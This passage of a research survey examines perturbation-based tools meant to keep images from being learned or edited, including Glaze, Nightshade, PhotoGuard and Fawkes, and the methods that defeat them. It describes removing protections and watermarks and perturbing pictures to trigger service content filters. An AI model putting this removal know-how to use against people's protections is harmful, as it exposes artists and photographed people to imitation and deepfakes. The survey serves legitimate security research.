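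Glaze appeared much less sensitive to this problem. When only a quarter of an artist's works were altered, 87.2% of raters still considered the protection successful. Perhaps a style that is only slightly off already looks wrong to an artist, whereas a face can be somewhat off and still be recognisable, but the two measures are too different to settle this. Reaching even a quarter can take an artist years. If an illustrator has 100 untreated pictures online and adds 25 treated ones a year, 20% of the pictures will be treated after one year and 33% after two. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that an imitator can train on the old work, which is a serious limitation for established artists.

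An owner who turns her pictures into unlearnable examples can keep a model from learning much from them, even if other training pictures are unaltered and the model's overall accuracy hardly drops. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, the classifier still reached 86.9% accuracy, but a classifier trained on only the clean 20% reached 84.3%, so the altered pictures had contributed very little.

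Nightshade's effect on a concept depends on what share of that concept's training pictures are altered. What a model learns for the word "dog", for example, depends on the mix of altered and clean dog pictures and hardly at all on pictures of bridges. In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and was about 2% of that number.

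In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million pairs, 0.047% of the pictures, or 282,000, are related to "fantasy". 2% of that is about 5,600 altered pictures, less than a thousandth of one percent of the dataset. This number grows in proportion to the number of fantasy pictures, regardless of how many other pictures the dataset contains. The same calculation gives about 1,400 pictures for "alien" and about 390,000 for "portrait", which is related to 3.28% of the dataset, so our photographer cannot achieve anything with Nightshade on her own. A film studio that owns most of the pictures of a character is in a far better position.

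These numbers are a long extrapolation from a model trained on a million pairs, in which an average concept had 2,260 related pictures. The often-repeated claim that fewer than 100 pictures are enough for Stable Diffusion XL also needs care, because it comes from continuing the training of existing models on only 100,000 pairs. Those models had already been trained on about 986,000 pictures per concept, out of roughly 600 million. At that rate, the 100,000 pairs contained only about 160 pictures for an average concept. Adding a hundred altered pictures would make them nearly 40% of the concept's pictures in the update. A model updated on a much larger collection would be much harder to affect.

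### Illustrations, visible damage and uptake

The inventors of these methods ran most of the tests, but *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training* (Januseva and Zarina, 2025) reports an independent one. Januseva and Zarina used 20 digital character portraits that Januseva had drawn and never published. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA eight times, once on the originals and seven times on versions treated with Glaze, Nightshade, Mist or a combination. Then 71 people, 45 of them artists, compared the models' imitations with the originals.

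The imitations reproduced the drawings' colours and stylised faces better than their texture and overall quality. Texture and quality were especially poor after Glaze at high intensity and after Mist at every intensity, but not after Nightshade or after Glaze at its default setting, which most artists would presumably use. The Nightshade result is unsurprising because the tool is not designed to stop the imitation of a style from 20 pictures. The result for Glaze is less encouraging than the 2023 figures, although it comes from one illustrator's work and an old model.

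Stronger protection is also easier to see. Januseva and Zarina found that Glaze left the faintest marks of the three programs. Nightshade produced noticeable flaws at high intensity, and Mist's strongest setting left a logo visible across the drawing. Artists may tolerate this more than expected. In the Glaze survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% would post pictures altered at the standard limit of 0.05, and almost a third accepted 0.2, where the changes are obvious. Many were already adding watermarks or posting at low resolution.

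Computing time may deter more people. Without a suitable graphics card, Januseva and Zarina needed two to three hours to treat one picture with Glaze and an hour with Nightshade. At that speed, a portfolio of 20 drawings would take 40 to 60 hours with Glaze. In 2023, Shan and colleagues had reported 7.3 minutes per picture on an ordinary processor. Artists who draw on a tablet may have no computer that can run either program. An online version, WebGlaze, avoids the problem, but Januseva and Zarina found it hard to get an invitation.

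The Glaze team still maintains the program. Its home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offers version 2.2 for Windows, which supports Nvidia's 50-series graphics cards. Version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack. Using Glaze and Nightshade on the same image makes the protection easier to detect than using only one. Martin and colleagues found that both programs leave regular patterns that follow the content of the picture, and that applying one after the other makes those patterns stand out more.

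People downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times between March and June 2023, and Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but regular use seems to be much rarer. Among the 45 artists in Januseva and Zarina's survey, four used Glaze, two used Nightshade and none used Mist. Another four used Cara, a social network for artists with Glaze built in. Two thirds did not protect their work when posting it, and most of the others only added a watermark or signature. The sample is small and consists mainly of students and hobbyists around the University of Latvia, but it suggests that download counts are a poor measure of how much online art is protected.

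### Newer methods, and video and sound

Recent work has concentrated on making perturbations faster to compute and more durable. Ordinary JPEG compression, which social networks apply to uploaded pictures, weakens many of them. *GAP-Diff* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight earlier methods on VGGFace2 faces after moderate compression. The similarity between the generated faces and the real people was 0.61 without protection, 0.53 with Glaze, which is not designed for faces, 0.41 with Anti-DreamBooth, and 0.25 with the paper's own method. As is usual in this field, the developers of the best-performing method ran the comparison. They train a network once to produce perturbations, with simulated compression as part of the training, and the network then treats a new picture in milliseconds.

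Zhang and colleagues list two other new methods, StyleGuard and AntiPure, both from 2025, as designed to survive attempts to remove the perturbation with a diffusion model. BAIT, from 2026, addresses a weakness of unlearnable examples. A pretrained model can already recognize what pictures contain, so it is less likely to come to rely on the false cue when an attacker trains it further. This weakness matters a great deal because nearly everyone who imitates a style or a face starts from a pretrained model.

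Most of the newer methods have so far been tested only on their inventors' own set-ups. Of the 15 methods for generative models that Zhang and colleagues put in this group, they credit only Glaze and MetaCloak with tests on outside systems or people. This count is slightly too low, because Le and colleagues also tested Anti-DreamBooth successfully on Astria, a commercial service.

For video, the closest equivalent in the same survey is TUE-V (2025), which plants false cues in footage to spoil the training of models that track objects across frames. It could help against surveillance but does not address video generation. Most of the survey's protections against fake video take effect when a trained model animates a picture.

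For sound, *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists HarmonyCloak, a 2025 method for making music unlearnable for generative models. In principle, a speaker could protect her voice in the same way, by altering recordings so that a speech model fine-tuned on them fails to reproduce it. The alterations would be limited by what listeners can hear. This would not help against a service that copies a voice from one short clip without training on it.

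### Which attackers these methods address

Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth target both people who download a model's weights and fine-tune them privately and people who upload pictures to a service that does the fine-tuning. Tests on Scenario.gg and Astria provide evidence that these protections work against the second group. Nightshade targets developers who use scraped pictures to train a new model or continue training an old one. Unlearnable examples target anyone who trains a model on the owner's pictures, but the evidence is strongest for classifiers trained from scratch.

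None of the four methods covers people who use a service without fine-tuning access. They can still prompt a model with the name of a famous illustrator whose style it learned years ago.

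## Changes to published images that act when a finished model is used

A stranger can fake a picture of someone by uploading their portrait to an editing app and typing an instruction. The photographer can try to prevent this by altering the portrait before publishing it, so that an existing model edits it badly. PhotoGuard was the first such protection for diffusion models, and later methods extended the idea to face swaps, imitation from a single photograph, and video.

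### PhotoGuard

The editor that PhotoGuard targets starts from a noisy version of the supplied picture's latent instead of from pure noise. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, describe two versions of PhotoGuard. The encoder version looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

E is the editor's encoder, x is the portrait, and z_target is the latent of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square. The program finds the change δ in 200 small steps, and no colour value may change by more than 16 levels out of 255. People still see the portrait, but the denoiser receives a latent close to z_target, which contains little information about the sitter.

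It still has the prompt, however. Salman and colleagues took a photograph of two men watching tennis and asked the editor for two men at a wedding. With the encoder version, the result still showed two men in wedding suits, although with visible flaws. The diffusion version tries to override the prompt as well, by minimising

‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²

Here f is the entire edit, from encoding to finished picture, and x_target is the picture the owner wants the attacker to get, such as the grey square itself. With this version, no wedding suits appeared.

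The diffusion version takes much more computation because it has to work backwards through every denoising step, rather than through one network as the encoder version does. This needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia A100 chip, so Salman and colleagues used only a few of the steps. *Anti-Reference* (Song, Lou and colleagues, 2024) later reported that PhotoGuard took 66 seconds per picture on a graphics card.

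The original test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 60 edits. For each picture, Salman and colleagues searched for a random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) that gave a realistic edit of the original. They then edited the protected version with the same seed and measured how similar the two results were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.58 for the encoder version, 0.50 for the diffusion version, and 0.75 for random noise of the same strength.

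These numbers show that PhotoGuard changes the edit, but not that it makes the edit worse. The published examples look obviously fake, but an attacker can try a hundred seeds on the protected picture and keep the most convincing result, and the test did not allow for that.

### What the owner has to guess

An image's owner has an easier task here in one respect than when she tries to spoil fine-tuning, because a finished editor's weights don't change. *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts both kinds of protection into the same portrait. To protect against fine-tuning, it uses two stand-in models and repeatedly retrains one of them. To protect against imitation from a single photograph, it only has to compare the altered face with the original repeatedly, using fixed face-recognition networks.

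But the owner must choose her perturbation without knowing the prompt, the mask or the model. The prompt is part of f, so to use the diffusion version of PhotoGuard she has to guess what the attacker will ask for. The mask matters in inpainting, where the attacker marks the part of a picture to keep and the model redraws the rest. In the wedding example, only the men's heads were kept from the original photograph, so any perturbation in the background could disappear along with it.

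Later methods deal with some of these unknowns. Zhang and colleagues list DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint among the protections against inpainting, and report that Anti-Inpainting was tested with different masks, prompts and seeds. PromptFlare disrupts cross-attention, the layers through which a prompt steers the picture, so that protection depends less on guessing the prompt correctly. The owner must also allow for compression during upload. *DCT-Shield* (2025) reports that stronger perturbations survive JPEG compression better but leave visible noise. Its method makes changes in the frequency domain instead of directly to the pixels.

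The model that someone will use on a published image is the hardest thing for its protector to guess. Of the 34 protections in the survey by Zhang and colleagues that act on finished generative models, only eight have evidence of working on models unrelated to those used to develop the protections. BlurGuard, one of the eight, did badly in a harder test. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations with PhotoGuard, BlurGuard and a third method on Flux Klein, an open-weight editor, then sent the perturbed images to commercial editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The perturbations spoiled edits made with Flux Klein, but the commercial editors returned high-quality images and mostly followed the instructions.

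Salman and colleagues anticipated this problem. They proposed that developers give the public a tool for protecting pictures against their own image-editing models, and train every new model to fail on pictures protected against the old ones. Owners would then no longer have to guess which model to protect against. The proposal only works if every developer whose model an attacker might choose cooperates, including those who publish open weights.

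### Making a service refuse the picture

The three commercial services check each uploaded picture against their content rules and refuse to edit any that seem to break them. MIRAGE, a method by Nasery and colleagues, alters an innocent picture so that this check classifies it as forbidden. This protects the picture without disrupting the editing model.

The program starts with a set T of forbidden images and captions. Sexual material works best because the services screen for it most strictly. The program then looks for the perturbation that maximises

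Σᵢ φᵢ(x + δ, T), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Each φᵢ is the average similarity between the altered picture and the forbidden examples, as measured by one of several open-weight models. These models stand in for the services' own filters, which nobody outside the companies can examine. In tests on 148 pictures, each service refused more than 88% of the edits. The prompt has little effect, because the service rejects the picture itself.

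MIRAGE has drawbacks that PhotoGuard lacks. It does not protect against someone who runs an open-weight editor on his own computer, where there may be no filter to trigger. Nasery and colleagues consider this the most effective way around it. The photographer also could not use hosted editors with these filters to retouch her own published picture, and a social network with a similar filter might remove the portrait as pornography. She could combine MIRAGE with PhotoGuard to cover both hosted and downloaded editors, but the two perturbations together would have to stay within the same small limit on visible change.

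### When protection helps the edit

Protecting a picture can also make an attacker's edits match his prompt more closely. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) applied PhotoGuard to more than 8,000 captioned photographs, then edited the original and protected versions with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their prompts were rewritten captions, some close to the original and some far from it. For a photograph of a girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house, and the far prompt described two cats on a couch. They used two automatic measures to score how well each result matched its prompt.

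Pictures protected with PhotoGuard matched the prompt at least as well as unprotected ones in 54% to 62% of cases for close prompts, depending on the measure, and 62% to 68% for far ones. A figure of about 50% would mean the protection made no difference. When the prompt asked for a famous art style instead, the figures were 68% and 78%. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, they were between 54% and 57%, which is close to no effect.

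Tang and colleagues attribute the result to the way a diffusion editor replaces noise with new content, guided by the prompt. They argue that the perturbation makes the latent noisier at each step, so more of the picture is open to replacement and the prompt has more influence. Edits also matched the prompt better on average when they used random noise instead of PhotoGuard, which supports this explanation. Salman and colleagues had found that the diffusion version of PhotoGuard reduced the match with the prompt, but they tested only 60 edits.

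An attacker who wants a fake picture of a particular woman needs the result to look like her as well as match the prompt. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) measured how much of the original survives an edit. They used InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows typed instructions, to edit faces, artworks and photographs of objects. The edited pictures' average similarity to the originals was 0.73 without protection, 0.45 with PhotoGuard and 0.27 with another protection method, AdvDM.

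The two experiments used different pictures and editors, but together they suggest that protecting a portrait makes edits of it fit the prompt better and resemble the sitter less. This helps a sitter who fears being recognised, but is much less useful to a news photographer who fears that someone will turn her picture into a convincing scene that never happened.

### Copying a face from one photograph

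An identity adapter is an add-on that lets an image model generate new pictures of a person from one photograph, rather than edit an existing picture. In adapters such as IP-Adapter FaceID and InstantID, a face-recognition network converts the face into a list of numbers that identifies the person. Extra layers feed these numbers to the denoiser without changing the model's weights.

Nightshade and unlearnable examples have no effect here because they work only when a model trains on the altered images. The perturbations from Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth could still interfere with a finished model that uses the same encoder or denoiser they were computed against. However, an identity adapter extracts facial features with a separate recognition network, which neither method is designed to disrupt.

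Jia and colleagues tested this with Anti-DreamBooth, Mist and two newer methods, DisDiff and Anti-Diffusion, using photographs of 100 people. The protected photographs were almost identical to the originals as measured by the recognition networks, with similarities between 0.95 and 0.97. On celebrity portraits, the faces FaceID generated had a similarity of about 0.41 to the real person, whichever of the four methods was used. With InstantID, the similarity was about 0.61.

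Their own method, DLADiff, first protects a portrait against fine-tuning and then adds a second perturbation, which minimises

Σᵢ cos(Rᵢ(x′ + δ), Rᵢ(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 11/255

Each Rᵢ is a face-recognition network, x is the original face, and x′ is the face with the first perturbation added. The cosine is close to 1 when a network recognizes two faces as the same person and close to 0 when it detects no similarity. Using several networks makes the protection more likely to work against an unknown adapter as well. On the same portraits, DLADiff reduced the similarity of the generated faces to 0.04 with FaceID and 0.05 with InstantID.

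The first perturbation is less dependable. When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with DreamBooth and used the prompt they had assumed when protecting the portraits, DLADiff reduced similarity from 0.58 to 0.10. When they asked for "a dslr portrait" instead of "a photo", similarity fell only from 0.36 to 0.26. In Zhang and colleagues' classification, DLADiff also has no qualifying test against compression, resizing or deliberate removal.

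A protection that works against editing does not necessarily work against adapters either. In *Anti-Diffusion* (2025), two editing programs turned a tennis ball into a green tomato when the picture had no protection or only Anti-DreamBooth, but the ball remained a ball when the picture was protected with Anti-Diffusion. Yet Anti-Diffusion was one of the four methods that made no useful difference against identity adapters in the experiment by Jia and colleagues.

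Song and colleagues compared protections across seven ways of exploiting a person's pictures. The table shows how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones in six of them, leaving out LoRA because it produced little likeness even from unprotected pictures. SimAC is an improved version of Anti-DreamBooth, and the last column gives the slower, generally stronger version of Anti-Reference.

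| Use of the pictures | No protection | PhotoGuard | SimAC | Anti-Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Textual Inversion, which learns a new word | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IP-Adapter, which needs one picture | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Reference-only, which needs one picture | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| EchoMimic, which makes a face talk | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
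| Magic Animate, which makes a body move | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

All three protections worked well against DreamBooth, but none did much against IP-Adapter or EchoMimic. SimAC seems to do well against reference-only generation, which feeds features of the picture into the denoiser's own layers. But Song and colleagues optimised each rival method separately for each use, so the 0.10 result doesn't show that a portrait protected against fine-tuning would also resist reference-only generation.

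Anti-Reference has to defend against all of these uses with a single perturbation, which makes it slow and fairly visible. The version in the table took 846 seconds per picture. A faster version uses a network trained in advance and takes 0.21 seconds, but it gave weaker protection in most tests. Song and colleagues built both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and acknowledge that neither can yet handle newer designs such as Stable Diffusion XL.

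Face-swapping programs, which put a person's face into someone else's picture, often rely on recognition networks too. According to Zhang and colleagues, AIR bases its protection on one such network, and the protection also worked against independent face-swapping programs. Adapter Shield, which protects against identity adapters, includes authentication so that people with permission can still generate pictures from a protected photograph.

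Protecting every picture also matters much more when one photograph is enough to imitate someone. Altering three of four photographs weakens the likeness that fine-tuning produces, but someone with an identity adapter needs only the unaltered fourth.

### Turning a portrait into a video

An image-to-video model animates a photograph according to a prompt. Protecting a picture against such a model is computationally demanding because each step of the calculation works backwards through the denoising of many frames. In *I2VShield*, Guo, Qu and Lu (2026) needed on average 22 to 41 gigabytes of graphics memory to use PhotoGuard against three open-weight video models.

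Guo and colleagues trained a small network in advance for each video model. The network takes a portrait and a prompt and produces a perturbation in a single pass, using 9 to 12 gigabytes of memory. They trained it to disrupt the layers where the video model combines the portrait with the prompt, and used a second network to penalise perturbations that made the portrait look unnatural.

I2VShield had a small measured effect on the videos. The effect was largest for Wan2.1, where a score for the subject's consistency between frames fell from 0.878 to 0.829, compared with 0.838 for PhotoGuard and 0.865 for random noise. For OpenSora, I2VShield lowered the score only from 0.924 to 0.921. The published examples look worse than one would expect from these scores, with distorted faces and scenes that drift away from the original subject. None of the scores directly measures whether someone who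 knows the person in the photograph would still recognise her, though this would matter most to her.

I2VShield also needs a prompt, which the owner has to supply without knowing which one the attacker will use. This may not matter much, because when Guo and colleagues left the prompt out, the protection was only slightly weaker on two of three measures and slightly stronger on the third.

### Tests on real services

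Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of sustained everyday use for any of the 34 protections. The developers of three had gone beyond laboratory tests and studies with human viewers. DORMANT's developers tested their protection against human animation on six commercial services, and IDProtector's tested theirs on several closed image generators. AIR's developers used Amazon's face-recognition service to judge the swapped faces. Nasery and colleagues and Song and colleagues also tried their methods on commercial services. All of these were single tests.

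A successful test on a commercial service may not stay valid for long. Nasery and colleagues, who reran all their experiments on 10 June 2026 to get their final figures, warn that providers can silently change how strictly they moderate pictures. A portrait that every service refused that day will still carry the same perturbation years later, when the filters may be quite different.

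## Why a published protection is at a disadvantage

The photographer has to settle on an alteration before she uploads her portrait. Anyone who copies the file can then take years to find a way around it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this order of moves eventually defeats any such protection. They wrote about face recognition, but the argument hardly depends on what the model does with the face, and other researchers have since applied it to image generators. It has four premises:

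1. Once someone has copied a picture, its owner can no longer change the alteration in that copy.
2. Whoever trains a model on the copy chooses the training method afterwards.
3. The face in the picture stays useful for years. A recogniser trained on photographs of a woman at 20 can still identify her at 30.
4. At some point in those years, a training method will appear that resists the alteration.

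If all four hold, the alteration only delays recognition, and the owner cannot know for how long. The trainer needs only one new method that works, so the alteration has to survive all of them. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each year's new methods, its chance of surviving ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

### A game in rounds

Researchers had usually tested such protections as a single exchange. A user alters her pictures, a company trains a recogniser on them, and the user wins if the recogniser fails to identify her in unaltered photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replace this with a game of many rounds. In round i, the user alters new pictures with a method Aᵢ and posts them. The company adds them to the pictures it collected in earlier rounds and picks a training method Tᵢ. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the user cannot change pictures she has already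 posted.

Suppose that in round 5 the company finds a training method that resists the alterations from rounds 1 to 3. It can then train on the pictures from those rounds alone. Even a much stronger alteration in round 6 makes no difference, because the company doesn't need the new pictures. A better tool can't help pictures that have already lost their protection, which is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the common description of the contest as an arms race, where each side can answer the other's latest move.

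The company can defeat the protection in two ways. An "adaptive" trainer gets the protection tool and studies what it does to pictures. This is easy because the tool has to be public for people to use it. The user cannot study the company's model, so she never learns whether her alteration worked. An "oblivious" trainer may not know that the tool exists. It waits for better recognisers to come out and runs them on its old pictures.

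### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes and LowKey alter portraits so that a facial recognition model trained on them associates the person with features their real face lacks. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. LowKey followed in January 2021 as a web application.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They treated 20 of the celebrities, one at a time, as the user. For each, they altered all of that person's photographs in the recogniser's collection, then tested the recogniser on unaltered ones. It gave each new face the name of the closest match in its collection. They averaged the results across the 20 celebrities.

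The tools worked well against WebFace, a standard recogniser, which misidentified protected users in 55% to 77% of photographs, compared with 8% for everyone else. Acting as the adaptive trainer, the researchers then ran the tools on photographs of half the celebrities and fine-tuned WebFace to treat altered and unaltered photographs of the same person alike. After that, WebFace misidentified protected users no more often than anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that found 99.8% of altered photographs and was almost never wrong when it flagged one. A company could use such a detector to discard altered photographs of a person when it has unaltered ones, and the police could use it to find people who are trying to hide.

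Waiting for newer recognisers also worked, although the dates weaken this evidence. The original Fawkes had little effect on any recogniser except the one it targeted. Version 1.0, from April 2021, always fooled its new target, Celeb1M, and also worked on several older recognisers. But it failed against MagFace and against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the CLIP recogniser. However, MagFace had appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so a company would not have had to wait for either. These failures show that an alteration may not work on a model its designers didn't consider, whether or not that model is newer.

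A separate experiment on ordinary object recognition is a better test of whether perturbations keep working over time. The researchers computed perturbations against four leading networks from around 2015. The perturbations also fooled other networks from that period, but had almost no effect on much later ones.

The update to Fawkes gave little protection to people who had used the original. When half of a person's photographs carried the old alteration and half the new one, Celeb1M made errors on only 6% of new photographs. A company concerned that a resistant recogniser would be less accurate for everyone else, as the CLIP one slightly was, can run its most accurate recogniser first and use the resistant one only when the first gives a low-confidence result. In the experiments, fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs needed both.

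### Copying an artist's style from protected work

With image generators, a forger fine-tunes a model on an artist's protected work. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They processed 18 protected pictures per artist in one of four ways, mostly with widely available image tools. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results and generated pictures for ten prompts.

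For each prompt, five annotators compared the picture made from protected work with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work, judging style and quality separately. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the copy made from protected work, so 50% means the protection made no noticeable difference and a rate near zero means it worked. The best single method had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. When the researchers kept the best of the four results for each prompt, annotators tended to prefer the copies from protected work. That comparison favours the forger, because the model trained on unprotected work produced only one picture per prompt.

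Glaze did poorly even when Hönig and colleagues made no attempt to get around it. Annotators preferred the copy made from protected work in 30% of cases, whereas the tool's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The researchers think this is probably because they used a different, popular fine-tuning script. If so, how well Glaze protects an artist can depend on which script a forger uses.

Protection also varied widely between artists, and an artist has no way to check how well the tools would protect her own work. A sample of ten artists is too small to explain the differences. The annotators were paid online workers rather than artists, because most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Most people who buy illustrations are not artists either, which makes this less of a limitation.

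The Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, had little effect for artists who were not famous enough for the base model to have already learned their style. This criticism does not apply here, because Hönig and colleagues found almost the same success rate for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

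In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team confirmed that the best method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. But the team pointed out that the method replaces much of the picture with model-generated content, so a forger who removes more of the protection also loses more of the style they want to copy. Faces, textured work and high-contrast work lose the most, while smooth, flat colours survive well. This could explain some of the variation between artists. But it didn't protect the typical artist in the study, because the annotators judged the copies after any such damage and still chose them more than 40% of the time.

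### Removal tools that work on many protections

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the adaptive trainer's strategy against artists' tools. They produced protected pictures with the public tools, trained a network to recognise what the tools had added, and subtracted those additions from the pictures. The network identified 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. A single network could also recognise several kinds of protection.

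With LightShed, a developer who detects pictures altered by Nightshade can clean them and train on them instead of discarding them as artists would like. For now, the LightShed project page offers the code only to researchers who apply for it, but a large company could build something similar.

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) passed protected pictures through ordinary image-editing models that anyone can download or use online. They did not study the protections' inner workings. Their eight case studies cover six schemes, and the table gives one result for each scheme.

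| Scheme | Purpose | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Stops manipulation of a face | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 78% |
| Mist | Stops copying of a style | Copies with the right painter among a classifier's top three guesses | 1% | 75% |
| SIREN | Shows that a model was fine-tuned on a picture | Generated pictures traced to protected ones | 100% | 2% |
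| PRC | Marks generated pictures | Marks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring | Marks generated pictures | Marks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE | Marks existing pictures | Marks detected | 100% | 88% |

Only UnGANable and Mist are meant to prevent misuse, while the other four provide evidence afterwards. VINE held up best, probably because it hides its watermark in coarse patterns that editing models tend to preserve, but a trivial edit then reduced its detection rate to 7%.

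The evidence on Mist is weaker than it looks in the table. It comes from 19 paintings by Van Gogh, whose style the base model already knew, so the Glaze team's objection to IMPRESS partly applies here. The classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4% of the copies. In a second test of Mist, 15 people compared generated pictures of cats. Even before any cleaning, they showed no clear preference for pictures from unprotected sources over pictures from protected ones, so the test cannot show how well cleaning removed the protection.

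Newer editing models generally removed protections better than older ones, which is the most worrying finding for owners. The companies that build these models want better pictures and have no particular interest in Glaze or Mist. The finding supports the fourth premise, that a removal method will eventually appear, and means a forger can wait for one. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make UnGANable resist one of the models by including that model when calculating the perturbation, but the protection survived cleaning in only three of 17 pictures.

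Protections that act on finished models are also at this disadvantage, even though they never have to survive training. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) makes the same argument about image editing, where an attacker can remove the protection from a picture and then switch to another editor.

### How well the premises hold

The Glaze team's main answer is that artists will update their tools and treat their pictures again. An artist can replace the files on her own website, and anyone who copies them later gets the new version. The team released version 2.1 in response to the attack by Hönig and colleagues. Toolmakers are also trying to anticipate removal. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), for example, describes a perturbation generator that learns during training to withstand light cleaning, so owners don't have to wait longer for each picture.

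Updates are most useful to people with little work online, such as a student posting her first portfolio. They help an established illustrator less, because web archives may keep the old versions of her pictures even after she replaces them, as Hönig and colleagues note. The problem is worse with faces. In the tests of Fawkes and LowKey, one unaltered photograph in the company's collection was enough to remove much of the protection. A company could also use only photographs posted before the first such tools came out, and then even a perfect tool would be too late for most adults.

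Secrecy might make the adaptive trainer's job harder. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool could make a secret random choice for each user, so that a model trained to resist one user's alterations would not automatically resist another's. They knew of no tool that did this and called it an open problem. Secret choices would not stop a trainer who waits. The Glaze team keeps its code private to "raise the bar for adaptive attacks", but this is weaker secrecy, because an attacker can learn a lot by running the program. Hönig and colleagues had only the released program, and Pleimling and colleagues did not need access to the protection tools' code.

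Whether a picture stays useful for years depends on what the attacker wants. It clearly does for face recognition and for sexual fakes, where an old photograph can do as much harm as a new one. But someone faking a scene from last week's demonstration needs a photograph that looks recent, and a forger trying to take an illustrator's commissions needs the style that clients want from her now. A protective alteration that lasts a year or two may be enough against these attackers.

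Finally, an owner could look for an alteration with a mathematical guarantee against later methods. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) describes one for image classifiers. It limits how much any classifier can learn from the altered data if the classifier's weights end up within a specified range. This covers some kinds of retraining and fine-tuning that the owner has not foreseen, but a trainer doesn't have to keep the weights within that range, and a new kind of network may fall outside it. The guarantee does not yet cover image generators, which are the models that worry most artists.

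### Protection as an added cost

A protection can be worth using even if a skilled attacker can defeat it. The Glaze team compares its program to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although attackers keep finding ways past them. The comparison is only partly right, because an updated virus scanner protects everything on the computer, whereas an updated version of Glaze cannot protect pictures that other people have already copied. Glaze is more like encryption, since an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages until he can break the code. People still encrypt their messages because most eavesdroppers never break the code and a delay is often worth having.

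Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should stop promising absolute prevention and measure how much a protection adds to the attacker's work. For protections against training, they propose counting the extra data, computation, adaptation and queries that someone needs to obtain a usable model. If a forger needs 40 pictures instead of 20, or an extra day of work, the protection has achieved something even though the forger eventually succeeds.

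*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) fits this approach. It assumes that an owner cannot change her data after publication and tests what a determined trainer can still learn from it. A classifier trained with a method meant to resist perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than with unaltered data. The paper calls the resulting model "largely unusable in practice". That seems too strong, since a model that is right three times out of four would suit some purposes, but the trainer did extra training and still got a worse model. The test covered only one kind of countermeasure, and a later method may close the gap.

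The extra work that artists' tools create for forgers seems to be shrinking. In 2024, a forger had to find out about the right image tools and process the pictures before fine-tuning. By 2026, according to Pleimling and colleagues, a forger could remove the protection by typing a simple instruction into a general-purpose editing model. A fine-tuning service could also clean every upload automatically, perhaps just to improve picture quality, which would leave its users with no extra work. A protection could still deter the many people who would try once, get a bad copy and give up. Nobody in these studies measured how many forgers would give up, so there is no good estimate of how much harm the tools prevent.

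### Whether false confidence does more harm

Critics also argue that a weak protection can be worse than none. People who keep their photographs off the internet for privacy lose that privacy if they start posting because they trust a tool that later fails. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make this argument about faces, and Hönig and colleagues make it about art. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) likewise warns of "only a false sense of protection".

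The argument depends on how people respond to protection. Suppose a tool stops half of all attempts to misuse a picture. If an artist posts the same number of pictures as before, she halves her risk. If she posts twice as many, the benefit disappears, and if she posts three times as many, she is worse off. With face recognition, the number of pictures matters less than whether someone posts any, because a company needs only a few to identify a face. False confidence is therefore more dangerous for a private person who could stay offline.

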